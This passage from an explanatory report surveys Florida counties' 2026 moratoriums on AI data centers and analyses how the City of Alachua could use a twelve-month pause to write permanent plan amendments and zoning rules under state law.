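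But a gas plant that supplies a data center runs around the clock, unlike a backup generator. WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount* reported complaints about noise and emissions while the project was still under construction. Suncoast Searchlight, covering DeSoto, noted that some gas-powered data centers will reportedly emit more greenhouse gases than small nations. In Vineland, the developer would still need the grid for the 15 percent of power its own plant wouldn't supply, and possibly for more when the plant was down.

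The same could happen in Alachua, where the broker advertises gas transmission lines next to the property. A developer could address concerns about water with closed-loop cooling and concerns about electric bills with a gas plant. Neighbors would then have more reason to worry about noise and air pollution.

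## How the pauses spread across Florida, and where they were refused

Alachua's October 5 vote was part of a wider move in Florida to pause data centers. Between May and December 2026, at least eleven counties in the state adopted a pause, mostly with no recorded vote against. Tallahassee and Escambia County declined because officials in both places believed existing rules already kept data centers out.

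### From Nassau County to Orange County

One of the earliest pauses grew out of a September 2025 press release, in which the Miami company NextNRG announced a long-term lease option on 1,600 acres in Nassau County, in the state's northeast corner. The company was considering a microgrid (a small, local power network) and described part of the land as "ideal" for hyperscale data centers, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Nassau County data center moratorium advances*. It did not specify the property, so residents had to guess where it was.

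Nassau County commissioners received a draft moratorium on April 27. Jacksonville Business Journal's *Nassau County moves closer to pausing data center developments with temporary moratorium* reported that the commissioners approved it unanimously at first reading on May 11. They adopted it in June. Citrus County, on the Gulf coast north of Tampa, had already adopted its own moratorium by a 5-0 vote on May 26.

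| Government | Vote | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus County | May 26, adopted 5-0 | One year | A request to rezone about 800 acres |
| Nassau County | June, adopted after a unanimous first reading | Up to 12 months | A company's announcement, with no application |
| Tallahassee | June 10, refused 3-2 | One year proposed | A motion similar to Leon County's |
| Hernando County | June 23, adopted 4-0 | One year | Worry about future projects |
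| Flagler County | August 3, adopted after a unanimous first reading | 12 months | Worry about future projects |
| Escambia County | September 10, no action | None | Commissioners relied on an existing ban |
| Palm Beach County | September 24, adopted unanimously | One year, for 50 megawatts or more | Came two months after the county rejected Project Tango |
| City of Alachua | October 5, near-unanimous first reading | 12 months | A land listing, with no application |
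| Leon County | October 13, adopted unanimously | 18 months, for large-scale projects | Pauses in nearby counties |
| St. Johns County | November 3, adopted unanimously | One year, for medium and large projects | Worry about future projects, with no application |
| Orange County | December 1, adopted | 12 months | Residents' concerns about large facilities |

Orange County, which includes Orlando, is the latest to pause data center applications. It had been planning a moratorium since mid-September (Pedersen, 2026, *Orange County plans a moratorium on AI data centers*) and has since approved it (Schueler, 2026, *Orange County approves 12-month moratorium on data centers*). The draft would stop the county from accepting, processing, reviewing or approving applications for data centers "or comparable facilities". It exempts projects that already have approval, so construction of a data center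 in Eatonville can continue (WFTV, 2026, *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County*).

Press counts of Florida's pauses are hard to rely on because they mix enacted pauses with ones not yet adopted. On June 12, *A one-year moratorium is placed on data centers in Pasco County* (Newborn, 2026) listed Pasco, Hernando, Citrus and five other counties, along with the city of Zephyrhills, as having enacted a pause, but Pasco and Hernando had not yet held their final votes. In July, Amanda Hill of Pasco's planning staff said that 25 other counties and two other cities had enacted a pause or were considering one (Tampa Bay Beacons, 2026). With Pasco, that makes 26 of the state's 67 counties.

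A stricter count includes only the counties that news reports say have adopted a pause: Citrus, Nassau, Clay, Hernando, Pasco, DeSoto, Flagler, Palm Beach, Leon, St. Johns and Orange. That is about one county in six, including two of the five most populous. This count is a minimum because votes in small counties often get little coverage.

The National League of Cities found that at least 76 local governments nationwide had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban by August, and that most had succeeded (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one local pause by then.

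### How one county's pause led to the next

The pauses seem to have spread largely because local governments copied one another. Speakers in Hernando pointed to Citrus and to Jackson County, in the Panhandle, and a county planner said Pasco had asked Hernando for help with its own draft. In Flagler, Commissioner Andy Dance cited Nassau as an example. Leon's commissioners acted after other North Florida counties had passed similar restrictions.

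Copying saves a small planning department a lot of work. Counties may also adopt a pause defensively, because developers are more likely to look for land in a county that stays open while its neighbors pause. Flagler's staff told commissioners that developers were increasingly seeking large rural tracts with room to extend utilities, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County advances 12-month data center moratorium* (2026).

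The counties moved at very different speeds. Hernando took three weeks from its first vote on June 2 to its last. St. Johns, south of Jacksonville, took 20 weeks from June 16, when commissioners agreed to discuss a pause at a future meeting. Jacksonville Today's *St. Johns County is latest to consider moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that Commissioner Ann Taylor had urged them to act before anyone submitted a proposal. A developer could have filed an application during the delay, but the county still had no active application in November.

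Some drafts also changed considerably. St. Johns first discussed halting all data centers but ended with a pause for only medium and large ones. Flagler broadened its draft. Before the final vote, Dance proposed removing the words "large-scale" and "large load customer facilities" so that the pause would cover every type of data center, and the county attorney agreed, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium*. Dance sensibly wanted staff to study each type separately, but the change leaves Flagler more exposed to a challenge under SB 180 over smaller data centers.

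Leon County's pause grew from one year to 18 months. Chairman Christian Caban proposed a one-year pause in June, saying he wanted to "understand the long-term implications of major industrial uses" (Anderson, 2026, *Leon County commissioners propose 1-year moratorium on data center projects*). The version commissioners endorsed on July 14 gave staff 12 months to develop possible regulations, leaving about six months for hearings and votes. The final vote was unanimous (Harter, 2026, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*).

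### Crowded hearings and hardly any votes against

Residents filled the commission chambers in Nassau and Citrus. "We're terrified. We don't want this," one speaker told Citrus commissioners, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze*. Some people wore anti-data center shirts, and others warned commissioners that approving a project could cost them their jobs at the next election. The crowds felt strongly but may not have represented most voters, though few commissioners would want to risk opposing them in an election year.

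The speakers mostly raised water, electric bills, noise and wildlife. In Hernando, some people also worried that the computer chips came from China, or that the government could use data centers to process surveillance data on Americans, according to Safuto's *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*. Commissioner Steve Champion said he was most bothered by "what they're doing with the technology". Permanent zoning rules can deal with noise and water use, but they can do very little about where chips are made or what a tenant's software does.

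Support crossed party lines. Strongly Republican counties such as Citrus and Nassau passed pauses, as did Leon and Orange, which lean Democratic. Keith Gross, a Republican candidate for Congress in the district between Panama City and Tallahassee, said he was "not a fan" of AI data centers or of the risk to drinking water. WUSF's *A potential AI data center sparks debate in Jackson County* (2026) reported that Yen Bailey, a Democrat running for the same seat, attended the Jackson County meeting on the subject. Sam Romain, the Republican Party chairman in Polk County, backed a temporary pause in Lakeland but not a permanent ban, according to Tampa Bay 28.

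Commissioners probably agree less than their unanimous votes suggest, because a pause lets people with opposite long-term aims vote the same way. In Leon, Commissioner Nick Maddox voted yes but said he did not know enough to say he never wanted data centers in the county. His colleague Brian Welch also voted yes, but he complained that politicians were "creating a boogeyman out of an idea" and said he would reconsider if a proposal offered benefits that the county could verify, according to WFSU's *Leon commissioners to pursue data center moratorium, block Flock camera grant funding* (2026). St. Johns Commissioner Christian Whitehurst, who also voted yes, told residents to use less data if they wanted less demand for data centers.

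The exceptions were in places where commissioners disagreed about scope or legal power. Lakeland's commissioners split 4-3 over how broad the pause should be. In Santa Rosa County, in the Panhandle, commissioners voted 3-1 in June to draft a 12-month pause. WUWF's *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that Commissioner Smith wanted to keep to one year at a time, arguing that the board had no power to enact a ban and that a "total moratorium" would be "easily defeated".

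### Named projects, rumors and no project at all

Lakeland, Pasco, North Port and DeSoto all wrote their pauses with a particular project in mind. By contrast, Palm Beach County commissioners rejected the project first, voting in July against Project Tango, a large data center planned near the Arden neighborhood and an elementary school. They adopted a pause two months later so that staff could write rules on noise, water and other concerns. The county expects to hire a consulting firm to help, possibly for $200,000, according to WIOD's *Palm Beach County Commission Gives Final Approval To One-Year Moratorium* (2026).

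Commissioners judged Project Tango under existing rules and did not need a moratorium to stop it. The pause applies only to projects of 50 megawatts or more, so the developers may return with a smaller one while it is in force. Even a 49-megawatt version, which is large by other standards, would count as small under the state's definition.

Costeines (2026) reported in *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons* that the Deltona Corporation, a real estate company, had asked Citrus County to rezone about 800 acres at Holder Industrial Park to allow data centers, but no one had publicly announced a specific data center there. The county's attorneys thought the moratorium would not apply to Deltona's earlier request.

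Deltona withdrew its applications anyway, according to Tampa Bay 28. If the attorneys were right, the moratorium did not legally force the withdrawal. More likely, the company saw a unanimous commission and a hostile crowd and judged that it would lose the rezoning vote, though it may have had other business reasons. A pause can therefore discourage a project it doesn't cover.

Nassau is the closest match to Alachua. In both places, a company with an interest in the land advertised it as suitable for a data center, residents took the advertisement as a sign of a coming project, and officials replied that they had no application. In Nassau, commission chair Alyson McCullough gave that reply at a hearing on a draft moratorium, so residents who doubted her could still get the pause they wanted. News4JAX's *‘Pass the moratorium’* quotes one of them as saying that "the best time to address the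 problem is before it becomes a problem". In Alachua, the first vote for a pause came almost five months after the city manager's denial in May.

Hernando, Flagler and St. Johns acted without even a rumored project of that kind. Hernando Commissioner John Allocco said the county needed time to study rules before anyone proposed a data center, Tampa Bay 28 reported. Dance called Flagler's approach "planning before permitting". Flagler's attorney, Michael Rodriguez, said a pause stops developers from rushing to file while the county decides on its rules.

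Acting this early spares staff from writing general rules while arguing with one developer, but it leaves commissioners with no real plans to study. Flagler's staff have to imagine the projects that might come, while Palm Beach's can start from what they learned about Project Tango.

### Tallahassee's refusal

Tallahassee and surrounding Leon County reached opposite decisions on a pause. On June 9, the county's commissioners moved toward a one-year pause. The next day, the City Commission rejected a similar motion 3-2, according to Sargent (2026), in *Leon County moves to pause large-scale data centers*. The majority relied on the city's existing land code, which City Manager Reese Goad said already ruled out such projects. Commissioner Jeremy Matlow, who wanted the pause, told Goad he was wrong.

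The majority's position has merit. If the code already bars data centers, a moratorium adds hearings and legal notices without changing what anyone may build. It could also do harm, because a city that pauses approvals might seem to concede that it would otherwise have to grant them, and a developer could quote that concession later. Under SB 180, residents and business owners can also sue over any new restriction, but not over an old zoning code.

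But all of this depends on Goad being right about the code. Leon County staff told commissioners in July that the comprehensive plan the county shares with the city does not address data centers, according to Smith (2026), in *Leon County commissioners to weigh one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*. The zoning code could still exclude them, but the plan's omission means the city would have to defend an interpretation instead of pointing to an explicit prohibition.

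Suppose a company applies to build a 60-megawatt data center on industrial land in Tallahassee. City staff reject the application because data centers are not a listed use. The company appeals, arguing that a data center is similar to a warehouse or a telephone exchange, which the code might allow. If the company loses, it can still ask the commission to change the code. The city would probably win, but it would have to go through the dispute. Under a moratorium, staff would have returned the application on the first day.

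Lakeland's staff read their own code the same way, but the city adopted a moratorium. That approach seems better for large projects, because a pause blocks them if the code doesn't and barely affects landowners if it does. For projects under 50 megawatts, Tallahassee's caution is easier to defend because a new restriction carries more legal risk. Leon County's later pause doesn't cover Tallahassee, since the city makes its own zoning decisions.

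### A ban in place of a pause

Escambia County, at the western end of the Panhandle, refused a pause because it preferred a ban, which is stricter. County Attorney Rogers told commissioners in the summer that a moratorium could conflict with SB 180. She proposed a ban in the county's general code, modeled on environmental protection rules, which would not have to go through the planning board. Rick's Blog, a Pensacola news site, reported that the hearing was planned for August 6. On September 10, commissioners did not schedule hearings for a moratorium and stood by the existing ban, according to *Escambia Commissioners Stand Firm On Existing Data Center Ban* (2026).

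Hernando's attorney, Jon Jouben, gave almost the opposite advice. He told residents who wanted a ban that it would amount to a "taking" under the Bert Harris Act, but that a pause of a year or less would not. DeeVon Quirolo of the Sierra Club said at the same meeting that the new state law let counties ban the largest data centers.

Neither attorney's argument is fully convincing. After the Palm Coast ruling on impact fees, moving a ban to another chapter of the code may not protect it from SB 180. Jouben's warning seems too broad, because few owners in a county with no data center applicants would have a good claim. But he was right that a short pause is safer than a ban under that act.

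In June, Jackson County's commissioners unanimously banned data centers, their accessory structures and affiliated businesses, according to WFSU's *Data centers in Jackson County are officially banned* (2026). The phrase "affiliated businesses" is broad. Depending on how the ordinance defines it, the ban could cover an electrical contractor's office or an equipment supplier that would cause none of the problems residents feared.

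### What business groups said

Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, said a moratorium in Citrus would "shut the door on billions of dollars in private investment", along with hundreds of jobs and new tax revenue. She compared it to the "outright bans" she attributed to Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The comparison was unfair, since Citrus adopted only a one-year pause and neither politician has much support in the county. No project had been announced, so the billions couldn't be checked. Her underlying point is stronger, because developers choose among many sites, and one that can't file an application in Citrus may not come back a year later. This argument applies best to a county that pauses alone. Once neighboring counties pause too, a developer has fewer nearby alternatives, although it can still choose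 another state.

In a June commentary, *Moratoriums aren't the answer on data centers in Florida* (Doyle, 2026), Kevin Doyle of Consumer Energy Alliance, an energy advocacy group, argued more broadly that the state's next period of growth would depend on digital infrastructure, which health care, logistics and finance already use. Supporters in Orange County made a similar argument about the AI systems that many residents use.

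Whitehurst made the argument most bluntly in St. Johns, calling it "the height of hypocrisy" to post AI-generated memes against data centers. He has a point about demand, because someone has to host the computers. But a St. Johns resident can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia or Texas, so local demand doesn't show that the county needs its own data center. However, if every county reasoned this way, none would host the computers.

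Some developers, such as David Miltenberger in Pasco, have asked for exceptions instead of arguing against a pause. This is understandable, since an exempt developer might even benefit from a pause that holds back competitors.

### The governor and the governor-elect

Governor Ron DeSantis has encouraged local resistance more than most Republican governors probably would. He said local governments could reject data centers and questioned supporters' job numbers, and his commerce secretary criticized the Fort Meade project. Pellegrino, by contrast, praised Fort Meade as responsible development under President Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Plan". But DeSantis signed SB 180, the law most likely to defeat a local pause in court.

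His successor, Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the November election for governor, sounds more favorable to the industry. Donalds has said that Florida should embrace emerging technology, support the industry's growth and adopt regulations to prevent spikes in electric bills, according to WOKV's *St. Johns Commissioners place moratorium on data centers* (2026). Such regulations are compatible with building many more data centers, and they don't settle whether a county should be able to refuse one.

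Donalds takes office in January 2027, when nearly all the pauses will still be in force. Citrus County's is due to end that May and Leon County's in April 2028. If he and the legislature decide that local governments have too much power over data centers, they could change the law before most counties finish their rules.

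## Using the twelve months to write permanent rules

A city that wants lasting rules on data centers has to study the subject, amend its comprehensive plan and then bring its land development regulations into line with the plan. The plan amendment usually takes longest because state agencies review it. Alachua has a head start because it was already revising its plan when the data center dispute began, but that revision is due long before a 12-month pause would end.

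### The December 23 deadline

Alachua notified the Florida Department of Commerce on December 23, 2025, that it would evaluate its comprehensive plan. A city has one year from its formal letter to send the state an update, according to the statute in Public.Law's *Evaluation and appraisal of comprehensive plan*. If the December notice was that letter, Alachua has until December 23, 2026.

A city that misses the deadline may not begin or adopt its own plan amendments until it complies. Private applicants can still seek amendments, and the city may not refuse one because its own update is late. Alachua could therefore be unable to add a data center ban to its plan while a developer applied for language allowing data centers. The commission could still reject the developer's request for other reasons, and a broadly worded moratorium might keep staff from accepting the application.

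City staff updated the population and land-use data early in 2026, then held a workshop in April and ran a survey until May 28. A draft was ready by September. The commission has to hold a transmittal hearing before sending the draft to the state. The hearing must be on a weekday, at least seven days after the city advertises it. For a hearing on Monday, December 21, the city would have to advertise by December 14.

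Two neighboring governments have postponed parts of their plan updates. Gainesville must send its update by April 30, 2027, but it has delayed adopting a new plan until the SB 180 problem is resolved, which it expects in October 2027, according to the city's *Comprehensive Planning* page. Alachua County staff held back changes that might count as "more restrictive or burdensome" under that law, according to the county's *Staff Summary and Analysis of Proposed Amendments* (2026). The county also left AI data centers out of its update because the subject needed more evaluation and community engagement. It has less need to act quickly than the city because it already reads its rules as excluding large data centers.

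### State review, month by month

Most plan amendments go through an expedited state review, but an update based on the seven-year evaluation must go through a slower one called state coordinated review. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) sets the time for each step. The calendar below assumes that:

- Alachua sends its draft on December 23, 2026;
- the state uses all the time it has;
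- nobody challenges the plan;
- the pause began on October 29, the earliest possible date.

| Month | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2026 | The pause begins and staff start their study | No state limit |
| December | The commission holds the transmittal hearing and the city sends the draft | 10 working days after the hearing, within the one-year deadline |
| January 2027 | State agencies, the water district and the county comment by January 22 | 30 days |
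| February | The Department of Commerce sends any objections by February 21 | 60 days from receiving the draft |
| March to June | Staff revise the plan and draft the regulations | Adoption hearing due within 180 days of the state's report |
| July | The state's data center study is due July 1 | Set by SB 484 |
| August | The commission adopts the plan on August 2 and the city sends it by August 16; Commerce checks by August 23 that the package is complete | 10 working days, then 5 |
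| September | Residents' time to challenge the plan ends September 1; the Planning & Zoning Board reviews the regulations | 30 days from adoption |
| October | SB 180's freeze ends on the 1st; Commerce rules on the plan by the 7th; the commission votes on the regulations on the 4th and 18th | 45 days for Commerce's ruling |

That would leave the city about a day to spare on the regulations. Starting the pause later would give the city more time at the end without moving the plan dates.

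The state study should arrive in time for both the plan and the regulations, but SB 180's freeze will still be in effect when the plan is due and will end before the regulations are. If Commerce's report arrives on February 21, the commission has until August 20 to adopt the plan, six weeks before the freeze ends. In August, the commission could rely on SB 484 to ban data centers of 50 megawatts or more, but stricter limits on smaller ones would be legally risky until October.

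The city could agree to extend the 180 days if it notified Commerce and anyone who had commented on the plan and was entitled to challenge it. But if the commission waited until October 4 to adopt the plan, state review could last until about December 9, around six weeks after the pause ended. The commission would probably do better to adopt the plan in August and save the limits on smaller data centers for the October regulations.

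A hurricane in 2027 could trigger SB 180's one-year freeze and block the October step, but not a plan amendment that the city has already sent for state review. That is a good reason to put the main limits on large data centers in a plan amendment and send it for review before hurricane season.

A challenge could also delay the amendment. People who live, own property or run a business in the city may challenge it, but only if they submit comments between the start of the transmittal hearing and adoption. Someone who spoke only at the Planning & Zoning Board's September 8 meeting would not qualify. An administrative law judge must side with the city if its position is "fairly debatable", and the winner can recover attorney fees. But even a weak challenge keeps the amendment from taking effect until the state issues a final order, which could easily come after the moratorium ends.

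The county's experience suggests that the calendar is realistic. The county notified the state in March 2025, and its presentation (Alachua County, 2026) projected an adoption hearing in August 2026, about 17 months later. At the same pace, the city would hold its hearing in May 2027, before the state study is due.

### Studying data centers on a small budget

OPPAGA, the Florida Legislature's research office, must hire independent researchers for the state study. The legislature requires them to identify issues particular to Florida and recommend where large data centers should go and how to reduce any harm. The study doesn't have to cover data centers under 50 megawatts, so it may offer little guidance on a 27-megawatt project like the one the U.S. 441 site could already support.

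City staff therefore can't leave everything to the state. They could start with local questions they can answer without a national expert, such as which of the site's parcels are in the city, which utility serves them and how much reclaimed water is available. The answers would help them choose limits on power and water use.

Larger governments can pay for more help. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County scraps resident task force for AI data centers* that the county planned to hire consultants for up to $2 million in place of a resident task force. That is ten times the figure WIOD reported, so the two figures may cover different work. In Alachua, $2 million would be about $176 per resident.

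Flagler County's approach looks more affordable. According to the Palm Coast Observer, Commissioner Andy Dance said it would include workshops, hearings and an educational effort through the Northeast Florida Regional Council. Alachua could also borrow from other governments' rules, but it would have to check the numbers against its own water and power systems.

### What Alachua's draft would allow

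The Sierra Club's description is the best available guide to the city's draft. The draft would allow data centers on Industrial land, require reclaimed water, and set a floor-area ratio of 0.25. Later regulations would set most other limits, including those on wastewater and buffering (the space or screening between a data center and its neighbors). The city could require renewable energy but would not have to.

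The Planning & Zoning Board, which only advises the commission, was due to consider the draft on September 8. A recommendation to remove data centers would strengthen opponents' case at the transmittal hearing.

A floor-area ratio is the total floor space of the buildings on a lot divided by the area of the lot. The 104 acres on U.S. 441 come to 4,530,240 square feet, so a ratio of 0.25 would allow 1,132,560 square feet of floor space, about four times what the broker lists there now. Built as a single story, that would cover 26 acres. Much of the remaining land could hold cooling equipment, generators and a substation, which don't usually count as floor space.

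The ratio is a poor guide to power or water use. Under the same floor-area limit, a data center could draw 63 megawatts at North Port's density and use about 12,000 gallons of water a day with a nearly closed cooling loop. It could also draw 227 megawatts at Project Swan's density and use about 2.6 million gallons a day with evaporative cooling.

The city's limit would apply only to land inside the city. Mainstreet Daily News reported that Dan Rittenhouse told commissioners most of the parcels were outside the city. If 40 of the 104 acres were inside, the limit there would be 435,600 square feet. At Project Swan's density, that much space could still hold an 87-megawatt data center.

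### The case for a ban and the case for conditions

The Sierra Club mainly objects that the draft approves the use first and leaves most protections for later. The draft sets no limit on electricity or water, and developers would not have to prove that nearby wells, springs or the aquifer would be safe.

Regulations could fill these gaps, and they suit detailed limits better because the city can update them without state review. But that also makes them easier to weaken: a later commission could raise a water limit with two votes a couple of weeks apart, as long as the new limit was consistent with the plan. The Sierra Club is right that a few firm limits belong in the plan.

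It is less clearly right about water. All the homes in Alachua use about 1.2 million gallons a day, so their wastewater could not supply an evaporative system that needed 2.6 million. If data centers could use only reclaimed water, the supply would limit their size. The draft needs to specify whether a company could make up a shortage with groundwater, because allowing that would remove the limit.

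The Sierra Club's proposed ban would cover "other high-intensity data-center uses" as well as large-scale data centers. "High-intensity" needs a numerical threshold, or the city and a developer could argue for months over whether the ban covers a 27-megawatt project. The zoning code would also need a matching ban, because the state's water-permit law refers to both zoning and the plan.

The best time to make this change is before the transmittal hearing. In its final review, Commerce may normally raise only the objections in its earlier report, but that limit does not apply if the city substantially changes the amendment. If commissioners sent the state a draft that allowed data centers and then adopted a ban, the state could raise new objections.

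Supporters of conditional approval argue that a city can keep the tax revenue and control the harm. Frank Davis, a retired surgeon who advises Bulloch County, Georgia, on groundwater and development fees, took this view at a county hearing. He supported a longer pause for study but thought a data center could add to the tax base "and still not destroy the environment", according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026). David Bennett, the county commission's chairman, said a $40 billion project on 150 acres could allow lower tax rates. Commissioner Ray Davis doubted that the revenue would make up for the water use and the land the government might have to take for power lines.

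Bennett's figure is far too large to guide Alachua, but even the earlier $300 million example would bring the city about $1.5 million a year. The argument depends on whether the city can enforce its conditions. Staff would need to read meters, test noise and penalize a company that might be the city's largest taxpayer.

SB 180 gives conditional approval a legal advantage. If the city's current rules already exclude data centers, allowing them under strict conditions would loosen the rules, so SB 180's freeze would not apply. But if the current rules arguably allow data centers, the same conditions could count as a new burden. City Attorney Scott Walker would need to decide which reading applies before the commission chose its wording.

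### Four possible results

| Result | A 27-megawatt project on industrial land | A 60-megawatt project on industrial land |
|---|---|---|
| The Sierra Club's ban | Depends on how the city defines "high-intensity" | Not allowed |
| Special permit with numerical limits | Allowed if it meets the limits | Allowed if it meets the limits |
| Industrial land only, as in the draft | Allowed, subject to later regulations | Allowed, subject to later regulations |
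| The pause lapses with no new rules | Depends on the old code | Depends on the old code |

A ban is the simplest rule to enforce and can pass quickly. WFSU reported that Jackson County's ban would begin on June 23, less than two weeks after the station announced the vote. But if a judge strikes down a ban and the city has no other standards, the city must rely on its old code.

A special permit requires a separate decision on each project, and its value depends on its numerical requirements. Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, considered rules that would require closed-loop cooling and, for any data center over 5 megawatts, on-site clean energy, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The energy rule would have little effect unless it set a minimum share of the data center's power that must come from on-site sources. Solar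 panels covering all 104 acres in Alachua would probably supply an average of only 3 or 4 megawatts.

Athens commissioners also asked for a rule keeping data centers at least 500 feet from any property line. If the Alachua site were a square, this rule would leave about 29 of its 104 acres for the data center. A square lot smaller than 23 acres would have no room for one. A distance rule can therefore protect neighbors from noise and also effectively ban data centers on small sites.

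Limiting data centers to industrial land keeps them away from most homes and prevents the conversions of old office parks that Flagler's staff described, but it doesn't protect people who live beside industrial land. It seems too weak as the only rule for a project that could draw several times as much power as all the city's homes.

The most sensible result for Alachua is probably a ban on data centers of 50 megawatts or more and a special permit for smaller ones. The ban would have the best legal support, and the permit would cover smaller projects that are still very large for the city. Commissioners who want the tax revenue from a large data center would reasonably prefer permits for every size.

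A lapse in the moratorium would cause the most trouble if the plan took effect in early October and the commission then failed to pass the regulations. The plan would allow data centers on industrial land, but the city would have no specific standards for them. Staff could still reject an application because the zoning code did not list the use, but the developer could argue that the plan allows it. The city can avoid this by stating in the plan that no data center may open until the regulations are in force.

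### Extensions, and signs that a city is wasting its pause

Athens-Clarke County began its pause in December 2025 and had proposed rules before its planning commission by February 5. On March 3, commissioners extended the pause to June 5 to discuss revisions. They adopted the rules on April 7, about two months before the extended pause was due to end, and immediately sent a second group of ideas for drafting, including water and energy plans, limits on size and clustering, and a plan for what happens when a data center closes. The county's four-month schedule is a poor guide to how long a Florida plan amendment takes, but it shows how soon staff can produce a draft.

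Bulloch County's case is less encouraging. Its 90-day pause began in mid-February, and on May 5 commissioners extended it to December 31. That night they also voted to begin work on a ban, although the planning director had already posted a draft ordinance to regulate data centers. Commissioner Toby Conner, who wanted a "flat no", said that with more studies "we can eat up more time". The planning director said a zoning change usually takes two to three months, so the county could probably have finished a ban well before the extension ended.

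An extension is reasonable when the city can name the work that remains and set a date for finishing it. It is harder to defend when commissioners still haven't decided whether they want a ban or conditions, because staff can't finish a draft without that decision. A pause is also easier to challenge in court if the city does no real work during it. Alachua lost a week to the meeting canceled in September. A similar cancellation on October 18, 2027, would do much more harm, because the regulations could not then take effect before the pause ended.

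Alachua's staff should have a draft of the regulations by late February, when the state's comments on the plan are due. They would then have four months to test the draft's limits on water, noise and power before the state study arrives. If they have only a list of topics by July, the commission will probably need to extend the moratorium before late October, and landowners could then argue that a pause of more than a year is an unfair burden.
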